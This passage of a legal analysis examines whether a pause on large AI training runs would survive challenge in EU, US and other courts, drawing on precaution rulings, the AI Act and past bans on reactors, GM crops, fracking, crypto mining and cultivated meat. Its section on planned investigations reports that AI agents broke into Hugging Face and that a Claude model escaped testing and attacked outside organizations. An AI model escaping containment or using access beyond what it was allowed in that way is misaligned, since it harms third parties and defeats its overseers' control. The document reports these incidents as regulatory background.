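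In *Swedish Match* (2018), the Court upheld the EU's ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco that people place under the lip. The ban dates from 1992 and applies everywhere except Sweden. A consumer group argued that snus helps smokers quit and is much less harmful than cigarettes, which remain legal. The Court found the evidence on quitting uncertain and noted the risk that snus would draw young people into smoking. It also accepted that lawmakers could treat snus more harshly than chewing tobacco, because snus was new to most of the EU and had more room to grow. A developer would object that the test statute's compute threshold ignores dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the Court has already upheld a ban on one product while a deadlier one remained legal.

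The last case, *Bayer CropScience* (2021), helps an agency that wants to restrict something it has already approved. In 2013, after new studies linked three approved insecticides to harm to bees, the Commission restricted their use. The Court ruled that new knowledge raising concerns was enough to reopen the approvals and that the Commission did not need to complete an exhaustive assessment first. But pesticide law already requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe. EU AI law does not, so a legislature that wanted the benefit of *Bayer* would have to write that burden into the license.

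### The restriction that failed

BASF, another chemical company, won a very similar case. The Commission had restricted its insecticide fipronil in the same summer, also to protect bees. In *BASF Agro* (2018), the General Court annulled most of the restriction because the Commission had not compared the likely costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, as its own 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle require. A brief assessment would have been enough, but the Commission could not produce one. On the same day, the court rejected the same complaint from Bayer because the Commission had considered the consequences of restricting Bayer's insecticides.

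A pause that the Commission ordered under delegated powers would have to satisfy the *BASF Agro* rule. A regulation passed by Parliament and the governments would be safer. In 2019 the Court upheld a directive tightening EU gun law even though the Commission, acting quickly after the Paris terrorist attacks, had prepared no impact assessment. The Court found that lawmakers had enough information from other sources. Skipping the assessment would still be unwise, given how little work the judges in *BASF Agro* required.

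The precautionary principle can also be grounds for suing an agency that does too little. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a limit built into the EU's broad discretion over risk. In the paraquat case, Sweden persuaded the court in 2007 to annul the weedkiller's approval because the Commission hadn't properly examined the evidence of harm. If an EU agency licensed a training run without examining the risks, a member state could bring a similar challenge.

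### What the AI Act already allows

The EU already regulates powerful models through the AI Act, which a developer would cite as the milder alternative to a pause. The Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

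The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) describes three of them in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion.

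None of these powers clearly lets the Commission stop a training run. The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to models that are on the market or about to reach it. A duty to reduce risk might cover training, but the Commission can impose one only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and there is no model to evaluate before training.

Developers have gone further by signing a voluntary code of practice, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but Meta has not. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding if the developer offers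 them to settle a concern. A company could in principle offer to delay its next training run, and the Commission could then make that pause legally binding on that company.

The AI Office may not have enough people to press for such a deal. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

### Whether the research exemption shields training

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. A developer would read these provisions together as a decision by EU lawmakers not to regulate training.

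By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large training run as the start of a model's life cycle, throughout which developers must assess risks. Developers should estimate the number of operations before the run starts, and if they expect it to exceed 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

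The two positions are compatible if the duties apply only to developers that go on to sell the model in the EU. The Commission could then fault a developer afterwards for careless training, but it would have little power over a company that was still training or had not decided whether to sell, and a pause would require that power.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every stage from early experiments to the final adjustments of a trained model. He reads the exemption for science narrowly, by comparison with EU chemicals law, which has lighter rules for laboratory research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year than for research aimed at a product. On this view, a run of 10^26 operations for a commercial model doesn't look like laboratory work. Pistillo acknowledges a weakness in relying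 on scale, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly science.

He also argues that the Article 2(8) exclusion ends when a company starts using a model internally, even before any public release. After that, only a model built and used solely for scientific research would stay exempt. If he is right, the Act covers a model that its developer uses to write code, but still not the training run that produced it.

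### The planned investigations

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 turned this into a practical dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

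According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares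 this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's argument about the escape itself is more convincing. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server hasn't been supplied to anyone. The Act does withhold the exemption from tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory, and these incidents were accidents. The Commission could make a sounder case, which Stanciuc also mentions, by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. For a model that the developer sells in the EU, the duty to assess risk covers the whole life cycle.

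The case for a pause would, slightly perversely, be stronger if the Commission lost. If the Commission wins, a developer can tell a court that the AI Act already covers dangerous testing and that a ban on training is unnecessary. If the companies win, lawmakers can point to a proven gap, because existing law doesn't cover dangerous work in the laboratory. In either case, the exemption wouldn't protect a developer from the test statute, because it is an ordinary provision that a later regulation can override.

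### Whether the EU has the power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The obvious basis for a pause is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws to make the internal market work. EU lawmakers relied mainly on Article 114 for the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), whose first article lists improving the internal market as a purpose.

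Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent ones that are likely to arise. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising on this ground, after Germany objected that banning tobacco logos on ashtrays and café parasols did not help trade.

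A developer would say that a training run isn't a product that crosses borders, and that a ban on training removes no obstacle to trade. This argument would be strongest if no member state was planning its own rule. Defenders of the pause would respond that if France licensed large runs and Ireland didn't, companies would move their data centers for legal reasons, which is the kind of distortion Article 114 exists to prevent. They would also point to the trade in computing services and in the models the runs produce.

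The precedents since 2000 mostly favor the government. In 2004 the Court upheld the ban on snus, an oral tobacco, under what is now Article 114, because some countries had already banned such products and others had not. In 2019 it let the EU prohibit certain semi-automatic weapons, even though the main concern was public security, because the directive updated rules that already harmonized the gun trade. A pause would therefore be easier to defend as an amendment to the AI Act than as a freestanding law.

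The new agency's powers need limits too. Britain challenged the power of the EU's financial markets authority to ban short selling, a bet that a share price will fall. In 2014 the Court upheld that power because the legislation specified when the authority could act and whom it had to consult. An agency free to refuse any training license for any reason would not pass that test.

### The test statute in an EU court

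A developer usually can't challenge EU legislation directly in the EU's courts. It would have to sue in a national court and persuade the judge to refer the question of the legislation's validity to the Court of Justice, which is how *Fedesa*, *Afton* and *Swedish Match* reached that court. But a developer whose application the agency refused could sue the agency in the General Court and argue that the statute itself was invalid.

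As written, the test statute would probably fail because it contains no grounds for refusal. Article 52(1) requires the law itself to define how far a limit on a right may go, and in *AGET Iraklis* the Court rejected an approval scheme with vague criteria. A short list of dangers that justify refusal, written reasons and deadlines would fix the problem, and American and Indian courts would want the same changes.

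With that list added, the regulation has good prospects. The aim is legitimate. On suitability, the developer would point out that most of the largest runs take place in the United States, so a ban on training inside the EU would leave the world's risk almost unchanged. The legislature could reply that data centers in the EU endanger people whose systems are nearby on the network, since an escaped agent may attack the systems it can reach first, but this argument is fairly weak. A better reply is that the legislature only has to avoid a manifestly inappropriate choice, and a ban that reduces part of a risk isn't one. The legislature could also bar the sale in the EU of models trained elsewhere without an equivalent license. That would reduce the risk more and look more like the snus ban, but it would burden trade with the United States and go well beyond the test statute.

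The dispute over milder measures would center on the AI Act. The developer would point to its evaluations, incident reports, recalls and fines, and propose strict containment during testing. The legislature would answer that most of these measures start after training, and that containment has already failed once. Under *Fedesa*, the judges would be unlikely to overrule the legislature on either point. They would be more interested in whether anyone had compared the options in writing before the vote.

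The Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, would be best placed to write that comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the panel warned the Commission in October that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. A published opinion from the panel, with estimates of how likely and how serious further break-ins would be, would give a court what *Pfizer* requires. The opinion would also have to explain the 10^26 threshold. Lawmakers already presume systemic risk at 10^25, so they can fairly describe a trigger ten times higher as restrained, but Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below 10^26 would make a judge ask what the threshold was meant to achieve.

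Delay would favor the government here as much as in the United States. Pfizer waited almost four years for its judgment and BASF nearly five, and a reference from a national court often adds more than a year to the national proceedings. Judges can suspend an EU measure before judgment, but only to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss seldom qualifies. In 1999 the president of the court refused to suspend the antibiotic ban for Pfizer. RT France got its ruling in five months under a fast-track procedure, but a developer without one could expect the 24-month pause to end before the court ruled.

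## How courts have treated bans on other new technologies

No judge has reviewed a pause on AI training, but courts in several countries have ruled on laws that stopped or restricted nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops, fracking and lab-grown meat. Most of those laws survived, usually without the government having to prove that the technology had hurt anybody. The EU's precaution cases fit that pattern, but the Indian cryptocurrency ruling is an exception. The clearest defeat came in Hawaii, where courts struck down two counties' bans on genetically modified crops because the counties had no power to impose them.

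### Nuclear power

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level radioactive waste. No such method existed. Reactors stored used fuel in pools of water on site, and nobody knew what permanent disposal would cost.

Two utilities argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act barred California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but that states decide whether they need more electricity and what kind of plant should supply it. He accepted California's explanation that its reason was economic, since a plant that ran out of space for its waste might have to close and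 its customers would pay for the loss. The moratorium would have been invalid if the state had based it on safety.

White didn't look into the legislators' real motives. He thought the inquiry pointless, because a state that disliked nuclear power could always refuse new plants on economic grounds. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse reactors out of fear for safety. *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, an article in an energy-law journal, warned that the ruling might let states interfere where the federal interest is substantial.

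A state that paused AI training today could give safety as its reason, because Congress has not put any federal agency in sole charge of AI safety. If Congress did, the state would need another reason, and the obvious one is data centers' electricity use. That reason would support a limit on data centers much better than a limit on training.

In Germany a farmer brought the opposite complaint, that the law on reactors was too lax. In 1972 officials at Kalkar had licensed a fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. The law required applicants to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", as Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I* quotes it. A state appeals court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for a technology that runs on plutonium, and it asked the Constitutional Court whether the law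 was valid.

In 1978 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's licensing law for nuclear power plants. It reasoned that Parliament had made the basic decision in favor of nuclear power, and that an open-ended safety standard could protect people better than a fixed one because it became stricter as science advanced. Officials had to rule out damage as far as current knowledge allowed, but citizens had to accept the residual risk from dangers that were, by the standard of practical reason, too improbable to consider. The constitution did not require certainty, and the judges thought that demanding absolute safety would prevent the licensing of almost any technology.

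A developer would quote that passage against an agency that refused a license because nobody could prove a model harmless. But the Court was describing the minimum the constitution requires of parliament, and it left parliament free to be more cautious. It also held that when the possible damage is severe enough, even a slight probability triggers the state's duty to protect its citizens. And it allowed officials to refuse an applicant who met every listed condition, because the technology was exceptionally dangerous. This would help defend the test statute, which gives its agency similar discretion, although the German law at least listed conditions and the test statute lists none.

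Despite the favorable court ruling, the SNR 300 reactor never received an operating permit. Its builders finished it in 1985, but by then the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the reactor, says that the project ended in March 1991 for political reasons. Officials had in effect stopped a technology for good without a law banning it.

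In 2011, a few months after extending the lives of Germany's reactors, parliament responded to the Fukushima disaster by setting a closing date for every one of them. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, which owned most of the plants, complained that the law took their property. *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) largely upheld the law as a reasonable limit on property. The court held that parliament could act on the accident in Japan even though nobody had found any new danger in the German plants.

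The companies did win compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer sell and for investments they had made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. A government that urged companies to build AI data centers and soon after paused training could face a similar claim in Germany, although the law itself would probably stand.

### Genetically modified crops

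Germany restricted genetically modified crops without banning them outright, although nobody had shown that the approved crops made people ill. Its Genetic Engineering Act, which parliament tightened in 2004, put the location of every field of these crops in a public register and imposed special duties of care on growers. It also made growers liable to neighbors whose harvests their crops contaminated, even if they had followed all the rules. Saxony-Anhalt, a state that wanted to attract biotechnology companies, argued that these burdens violated property rights, occupational freedom and freedom of research.

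Germany's Constitutional Court upheld every challenged provision of the country's Genetic Engineering Act in November 2010. It reasoned that genetic engineering interferes with the basic structures of life and that its spread might be difficult or impossible to reverse. Because scientists had not settled the long-term effects, parliament had a special duty of care and could regulate without empirical proof of danger. Supporters of a pause make nearly the same argument about AI.

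The judges also accepted that the liability rules burdened university field trials, but decided that the interests of neighbors and the environment justified the burden. Of these cases, this one comes closest to ruling on whether the state may restrict an experiment because of what might escape from it. It would be stronger authority for a pause if the act had forbidden the trials, but researchers could still plant their crops if they registered the field and accepted the liability.

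Two Hawaiian counties imposed bans on genetically modified crops. In 2013 the council of Hawaii County banned most open-air growing of these crops but exempted existing growers, many of whom raised a papaya modified to resist a devastating virus. In 2014 voters in Maui County narrowly approved a moratorium on growing or testing modified crops, which could end only after the county had studied their effects on health and the environment. Seed companies, which used the islands' long growing season to develop new varieties, had spent nearly $8 million to defeat the measure. Supporters feared contaminated harvests and heavy pesticide use, while opponents replied that regulators had found the approved crops safe.

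The Ninth Circuit ruled against both counties in November 2016, without deciding who was right about the risks. A federal plant-protection law prevents states and counties from adding their own rules for plants that the Agriculture Department regulates as possible pests, which includes many modified crops in field trials. Once the department clears a crop, that law no longer blocks such rules. But Hawaii's legislature had given the state's agriculture department comprehensive control over harmful plants, and the judges concluded that this ruled out county bans. Federal law would not have prevented the state itself from banning the cleared crops.

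Maui's measure lost in court because the county lacked the power to enact it, even though the measure was temporary, depended on scientific study, and had won a majority vote. A city or county that paused AI training, perhaps because a large data center stood within its borders, could easily lose for the same reason.

### Fracking in France

France banned hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, for oil and gas in July 2011. Fracking injects water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release the fuel. Protests had spread across the southeast, where companies held permits to explore for shale gas. No company was producing shale gas in France, so most of the evidence of harm came from disputed reports of polluted water in the United States.

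Schuepbach Energy, a Texas company, lost two exploration permits because of the ban and challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of enterprise and property rights, and that it was unequal because firms drilling for geothermal heat could still fracture rock.

On 11 October 2013, France's Constitutional Council upheld the country's ban on hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. It held that parliament had a legitimate interest in protecting the environment and that the restriction was not disproportionate, given the knowledge and technology of the time. It accepted that the law could treat geothermal drilling differently because the number of wells, the kind of rock and the additives in the water were different. It also held that canceling drilling permits took no property, because the permits were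 temporary permissions from the state.

Schuepbach also argued that a permanent ban went too far because the precautionary principle, which is part of France's constitution, calls for provisional measures. The Council treated this argument as irrelevant to a permanent ban, so French lawmakers did not need to set an end date. The ruling on geothermal drilling would help a government explain why a law restricts large training runs and not other heavy computing. It would be less useful against the objection that dangerous models can come from smaller runs, since France had banned the technique at every scale.

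### Crypto mining in British Columbia

In December 2022, the Canadian province of British Columbia paused a kind of large-scale computing by telling BC Hydro, the public power company, that for 18 months it did not have to connect new cryptocurrency-mining projects. Miners run warehouses full of chips that compete to solve calculations and earn coins. The government said the industry used huge amounts of electricity and created few jobs.

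Conifex Timber, a forestry company, had planned two such data centers, which would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. It argued that the cabinet had exceeded its powers and that the utility had to serve its customers without unfair discrimination. Justice Michael Tammen of the provincial Supreme Court upheld the order in February 2024 because he found it reasonable. He held that the province could rely on forecasts of demand and did not have to wait for a shortage. The province later announced that it would make the ban, originally limited to 18 months, permanent.

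The facts of this case are the closest of any to a pause on AI, but the province was rationing electricity and did not object to what the chips calculated. The ruling therefore supports a halt on data centers, such as the one in S. 4214, more than it supports the test statute. Conifex also made no constitutional free-expression claim, so the judge could apply a lenient standard.

### Cultivated meat

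Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells outside an animal. Upside Foods, a California startup, takes cells from its cell bank, feeds them nutrients in a vessel called a cultivator, and shapes the result into something like a chicken breast. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the company's safety evidence in 2022 and said it had no further questions. The Agriculture Department then approved the label and began inspecting the plant.

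In 2024 Florida became the first state to ban making or selling cultivated meat. Selling it is a misdemeanor, and a restaurant that does so can lose its permit. Officials called the product experimental and spoke openly about the threat to Florida's farmers. Texas followed with a ban on sales from 1 September 2025 to 1 September 2027, the same length as the test statute. According to the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents cultivated meat companies in both states, a leading sponsor told the Texas House that "the goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry".

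In each state, the companies argued that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act overrides the ban and that the ban violates the Constitution's implied limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The California pork producers had invoked those limits without success.

The Eleventh Circuit rejected Upside Foods' argument that the federal poultry act overrides Florida's ban on cultivated chicken. The act stops states from adding their own rules on ingredients or on a plant's premises, facilities and operations. In March 2026, Judge Brasher wrote for the court in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* that a "pure product ban" does neither. A state decides whether to allow a chicken product, and the federal government regulates how companies make it if the state does. Upside claimed that Florida had banned an ingredient, cultivated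 cells, but Brasher replied that no recipe book would list chicken cells as an ingredient of fried chicken.

Brasher also explained that a Florida law would have been invalid if it had told Upside how to harvest its cells, what to build the cultivator from or how to dispose of its waste. If Congress passed a similar act for AI and a state adopted the test statute, a developer could use this distinction against the statute. A limit on training operations concerns the way a company makes a model, and a developer that produced an equally capable model with fewer operations would comply. A state ban on models with certain abilities would look more like Florida's ban on a product. The House draft bill avoids this question because it would block both kinds of state law.

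The ruling gives developers one procedural advantage, since they could sue over a state pause without waiting for federal officials to act. Florida had argued that only the federal government could enforce the poultry act, and the trial judge agreed. Brasher disagreed, reasoning that a company facing prosecution under a state law may ask a court to stop the prosecution if federal law overrides the state law.

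The Eleventh Circuit decided only that the poultry argument did not justify suspending Florida's ban on lab-grown meat, so the ruling is less final than Goñi-Lessan (2026) makes it sound in *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat*. The claim about interstate commerce is still before the trial court, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*.

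Judge Mark Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida allowed Upside's claim that Florida's ban on cultivated meat discriminates against products from other states to continue in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The text of the ban treats all companies alike. But nobody makes cultivated meat in Florida, so if cultivated meat competes with ordinary meat, the law keeps out products from other states and shields local ranchers. Walker distinguished California's ban on force-fed foie gras and Illinois's ban on slaughtering horses for food, because no local producer gained from either. Upside still has to prove that the two kinds of meat compete. If it proves its case, Florida will have to show under "rigorous scrutiny" that its ban serves a legitimate purpose that it could not achieve without discriminating.

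A state pause on AI could run into the same problem if its sponsors talked too much about jobs. A state with no frontier developers that banned out-of-state models to protect its own software firms would be in roughly Florida's position. The pause would be safer if legislators talked mainly about cyberattacks.

In Texas, Judge Alan Albright left the ban in force in *Wild Type, Inc. v. Shuford* (2026) without deciding whether the commerce claim was likely to succeed. He found no irreparable harm because the ban lasts only two years, the companies had no contracts in Texas, and Upside had made only one sale there. He also thought it wrong to suspend a whole state law for two companies that were just starting to do business in the state.

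Frontier developers have plenty of contracts, so part of this reasoning wouldn't apply to them. The part about the ban's two-year length would apply, but it is weaker because the damage from a short ban, though smaller, is no easier to repair. The companies appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the Institute for Justice filed its *Plaintiffs-Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2026) in June. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the ban has less than nine months left.

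### Why some bans stood and others fell

The table sets these cases beside the Indian cryptocurrency ruling. The year is that of the ruling.

| Measure | Who imposed it | End date | Evidence of harm | Main ground of challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor licensing, Kalkar (1978) | National parliament | None | Possible accidents | Law too loose to protect the public | Upheld |
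| California halt on new reactors (1983) | State legislature | Once a waste method exists | Forecasts of cost | Federal law | Upheld |
| German rules on modified crops (2010) | National parliament | None | Unsettled science | Occupation, property, research | Upheld |
| French fracking ban (2013) | National parliament | None | Mostly reports from abroad | Enterprise, property, equality | Upheld |
| German nuclear phase-out (2016) | National parliament | None | Accident in Japan | Property | Largely upheld, some compensation |
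| Hawaii and Maui county crop bans (2016) | County council; county voters | Maui only, after studies | Disputed | Federal and state law | Struck down |
| Indian order on crypto banking (2020) | Central bank | None | No harm to banks | Freedom to trade | Struck down |
| British Columbia pause on power for crypto mining (2024) | Provincial cabinet | 18 months | Forecasts of demand | Limits of cabinet's power | Upheld |
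| Texas cultivated-meat ban (2026) | State legislature | 24 months | Federal review found no problem | Federal law, interstate commerce | In force, appeal pending |
| Florida cultivated-meat ban (2026) | State legislature | None | Federal review found no problem | Federal law, interstate commerce | In force, commerce claim pending |

The type of body that imposed the measure explains the results better than anything else in the table. National parliaments won all four of their cases, while counties and a central bank lost the other two. A national parliament usually has clear authority to make the choice, and it can change any other statute that stands in the way. The Reserve Bank also had authority, but its order targeted crypto trading, which Parliament had left legal. Judges' respect for elections alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Maui's voters had approved their moratorium directly.

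Licensing agencies can also lose in court when their repeated refusals effectively create a ban. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit told the FDA to "rethink" its repeated refusals of flavored e-cigarettes, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. The judges held that the refusals amounted to a rule, which the agency should have announced in advance and opened to public comment. If the agency under the test statute refused every application for a type of model, such as those that can write code, developers could make the same argument.

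The strength of the evidence does little to explain which bans survived. Florida and Texas have kept their bans in force although federal regulators raised no objection to the product's safety. France and Germany acted mostly on events in other countries or on unsettled science. Among the measures in the table, only the Indian order failed because the evidence was too weak. But most challengers brought claims that don't require a government to prove danger. For instance, an American court deciding whether federal law overrides a state ban doesn't consider whether the ban is wise.

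A time limit helped Texas avoid an injunction, and the *Tahoe-Sierra* ruling on the Lake Tahoe building moratorium suggests that time limits also weaken claims for compensation. But France's ban survived without an end date, and Maui's moratorium failed even though it was temporary.

The right a challenger invokes can matter more than how drastic the law is, as two Texas rulings show. Besides the meat ban, the legislature passed a law requiring a warning label on foods containing any of 44 listed ingredients. The label would have said that authorities in Australia, Canada, the EU or the United Kingdom do not recommend the ingredient for human consumption. Food and drink manufacturers argued that the law forced them to speak. A federal court in the same district that had left the meat ban in force suspended the labeling rule on 11 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Industry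 Plaintiffs Secure Preliminary Injunction, Pausing Enforcement of Texas’ Novel Ingredient-Warning Law* (2026).

The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) explains why the manufacturers won. The court thought strict scrutiny probably applied because the state had dictated the words on the label. It thought the rule would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, because Texas could have run its own advertising campaign about the ingredients. Because their claim concerned speech, the manufacturers did not have to show lost contracts. Under the two rulings, Texas could ban a food that federal regulators had cleared but could not make a company print a warning on a food it still allowed. The state had also argued its case poorly, and neither ruling is final, but a developer deciding what to plead would notice the contrast.

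### What these cases leave out

Ten measures are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. They are mostly well-known disputes that reached senior courts, so the table omits bans that nobody challenged or that legislators repealed after a lawsuit began. Legislators may also avoid passing laws that their lawyers expect courts to strike down, which would make bans look safer than they are. The German measures on Kalkar and modified crops were not bans, and the rulings on meat are preliminary. The table therefore does not show that a pause has an eight-in-ten chance of being upheld.

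A training pause by a single country is harder to defend on suitability than most of these bans. Shale gas stays where it is and a reactor takes years to build, but a developer can rent computing power in another country within weeks. France could end fracking on its territory completely, whereas a country that paused training might still be exposed to models from abroad. A sales ban like Florida's stops imports at the shop, but it would not stop a foreign agent that attacks computers over the internet.

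AI also advances much faster than nuclear technology. California's definition of a nuclear plant could stay accurate through decades of waiting for a waste repository, but a compute threshold goes out of date much sooner. A judge could therefore uphold the test statute in its first month and reasonably doubt it in its twentieth.

The biggest difference is that none of these challengers could plausibly claim the banned product was speech. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a gas plant, so a customer who can't buy nuclear power loses no information. Saxony-Anhalt's claim about research came closest, but it concerned the freedom to run field trials, and nobody thought the modified plants expressed anything.

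The meat cases show that a product can closely reflect its makers' values without becoming speech. Upside's founder, Uma Valeti, decided after visiting a slaughterhouse that there had to be a better way to feed people, and the company built its product around that belief. Its lawyers could have described cultivated chicken as an argument against killing animals, but they made claims about poultry inspection and interstate commerce instead, presumably because they expected a judge to see the product as food. A government defending a pause would likewise argue that training a developer's values into a model does not make the model speech. Developers would answer that a language model, unlike a chicken breast, can explain its developer's values in as much detail as the reader wants.
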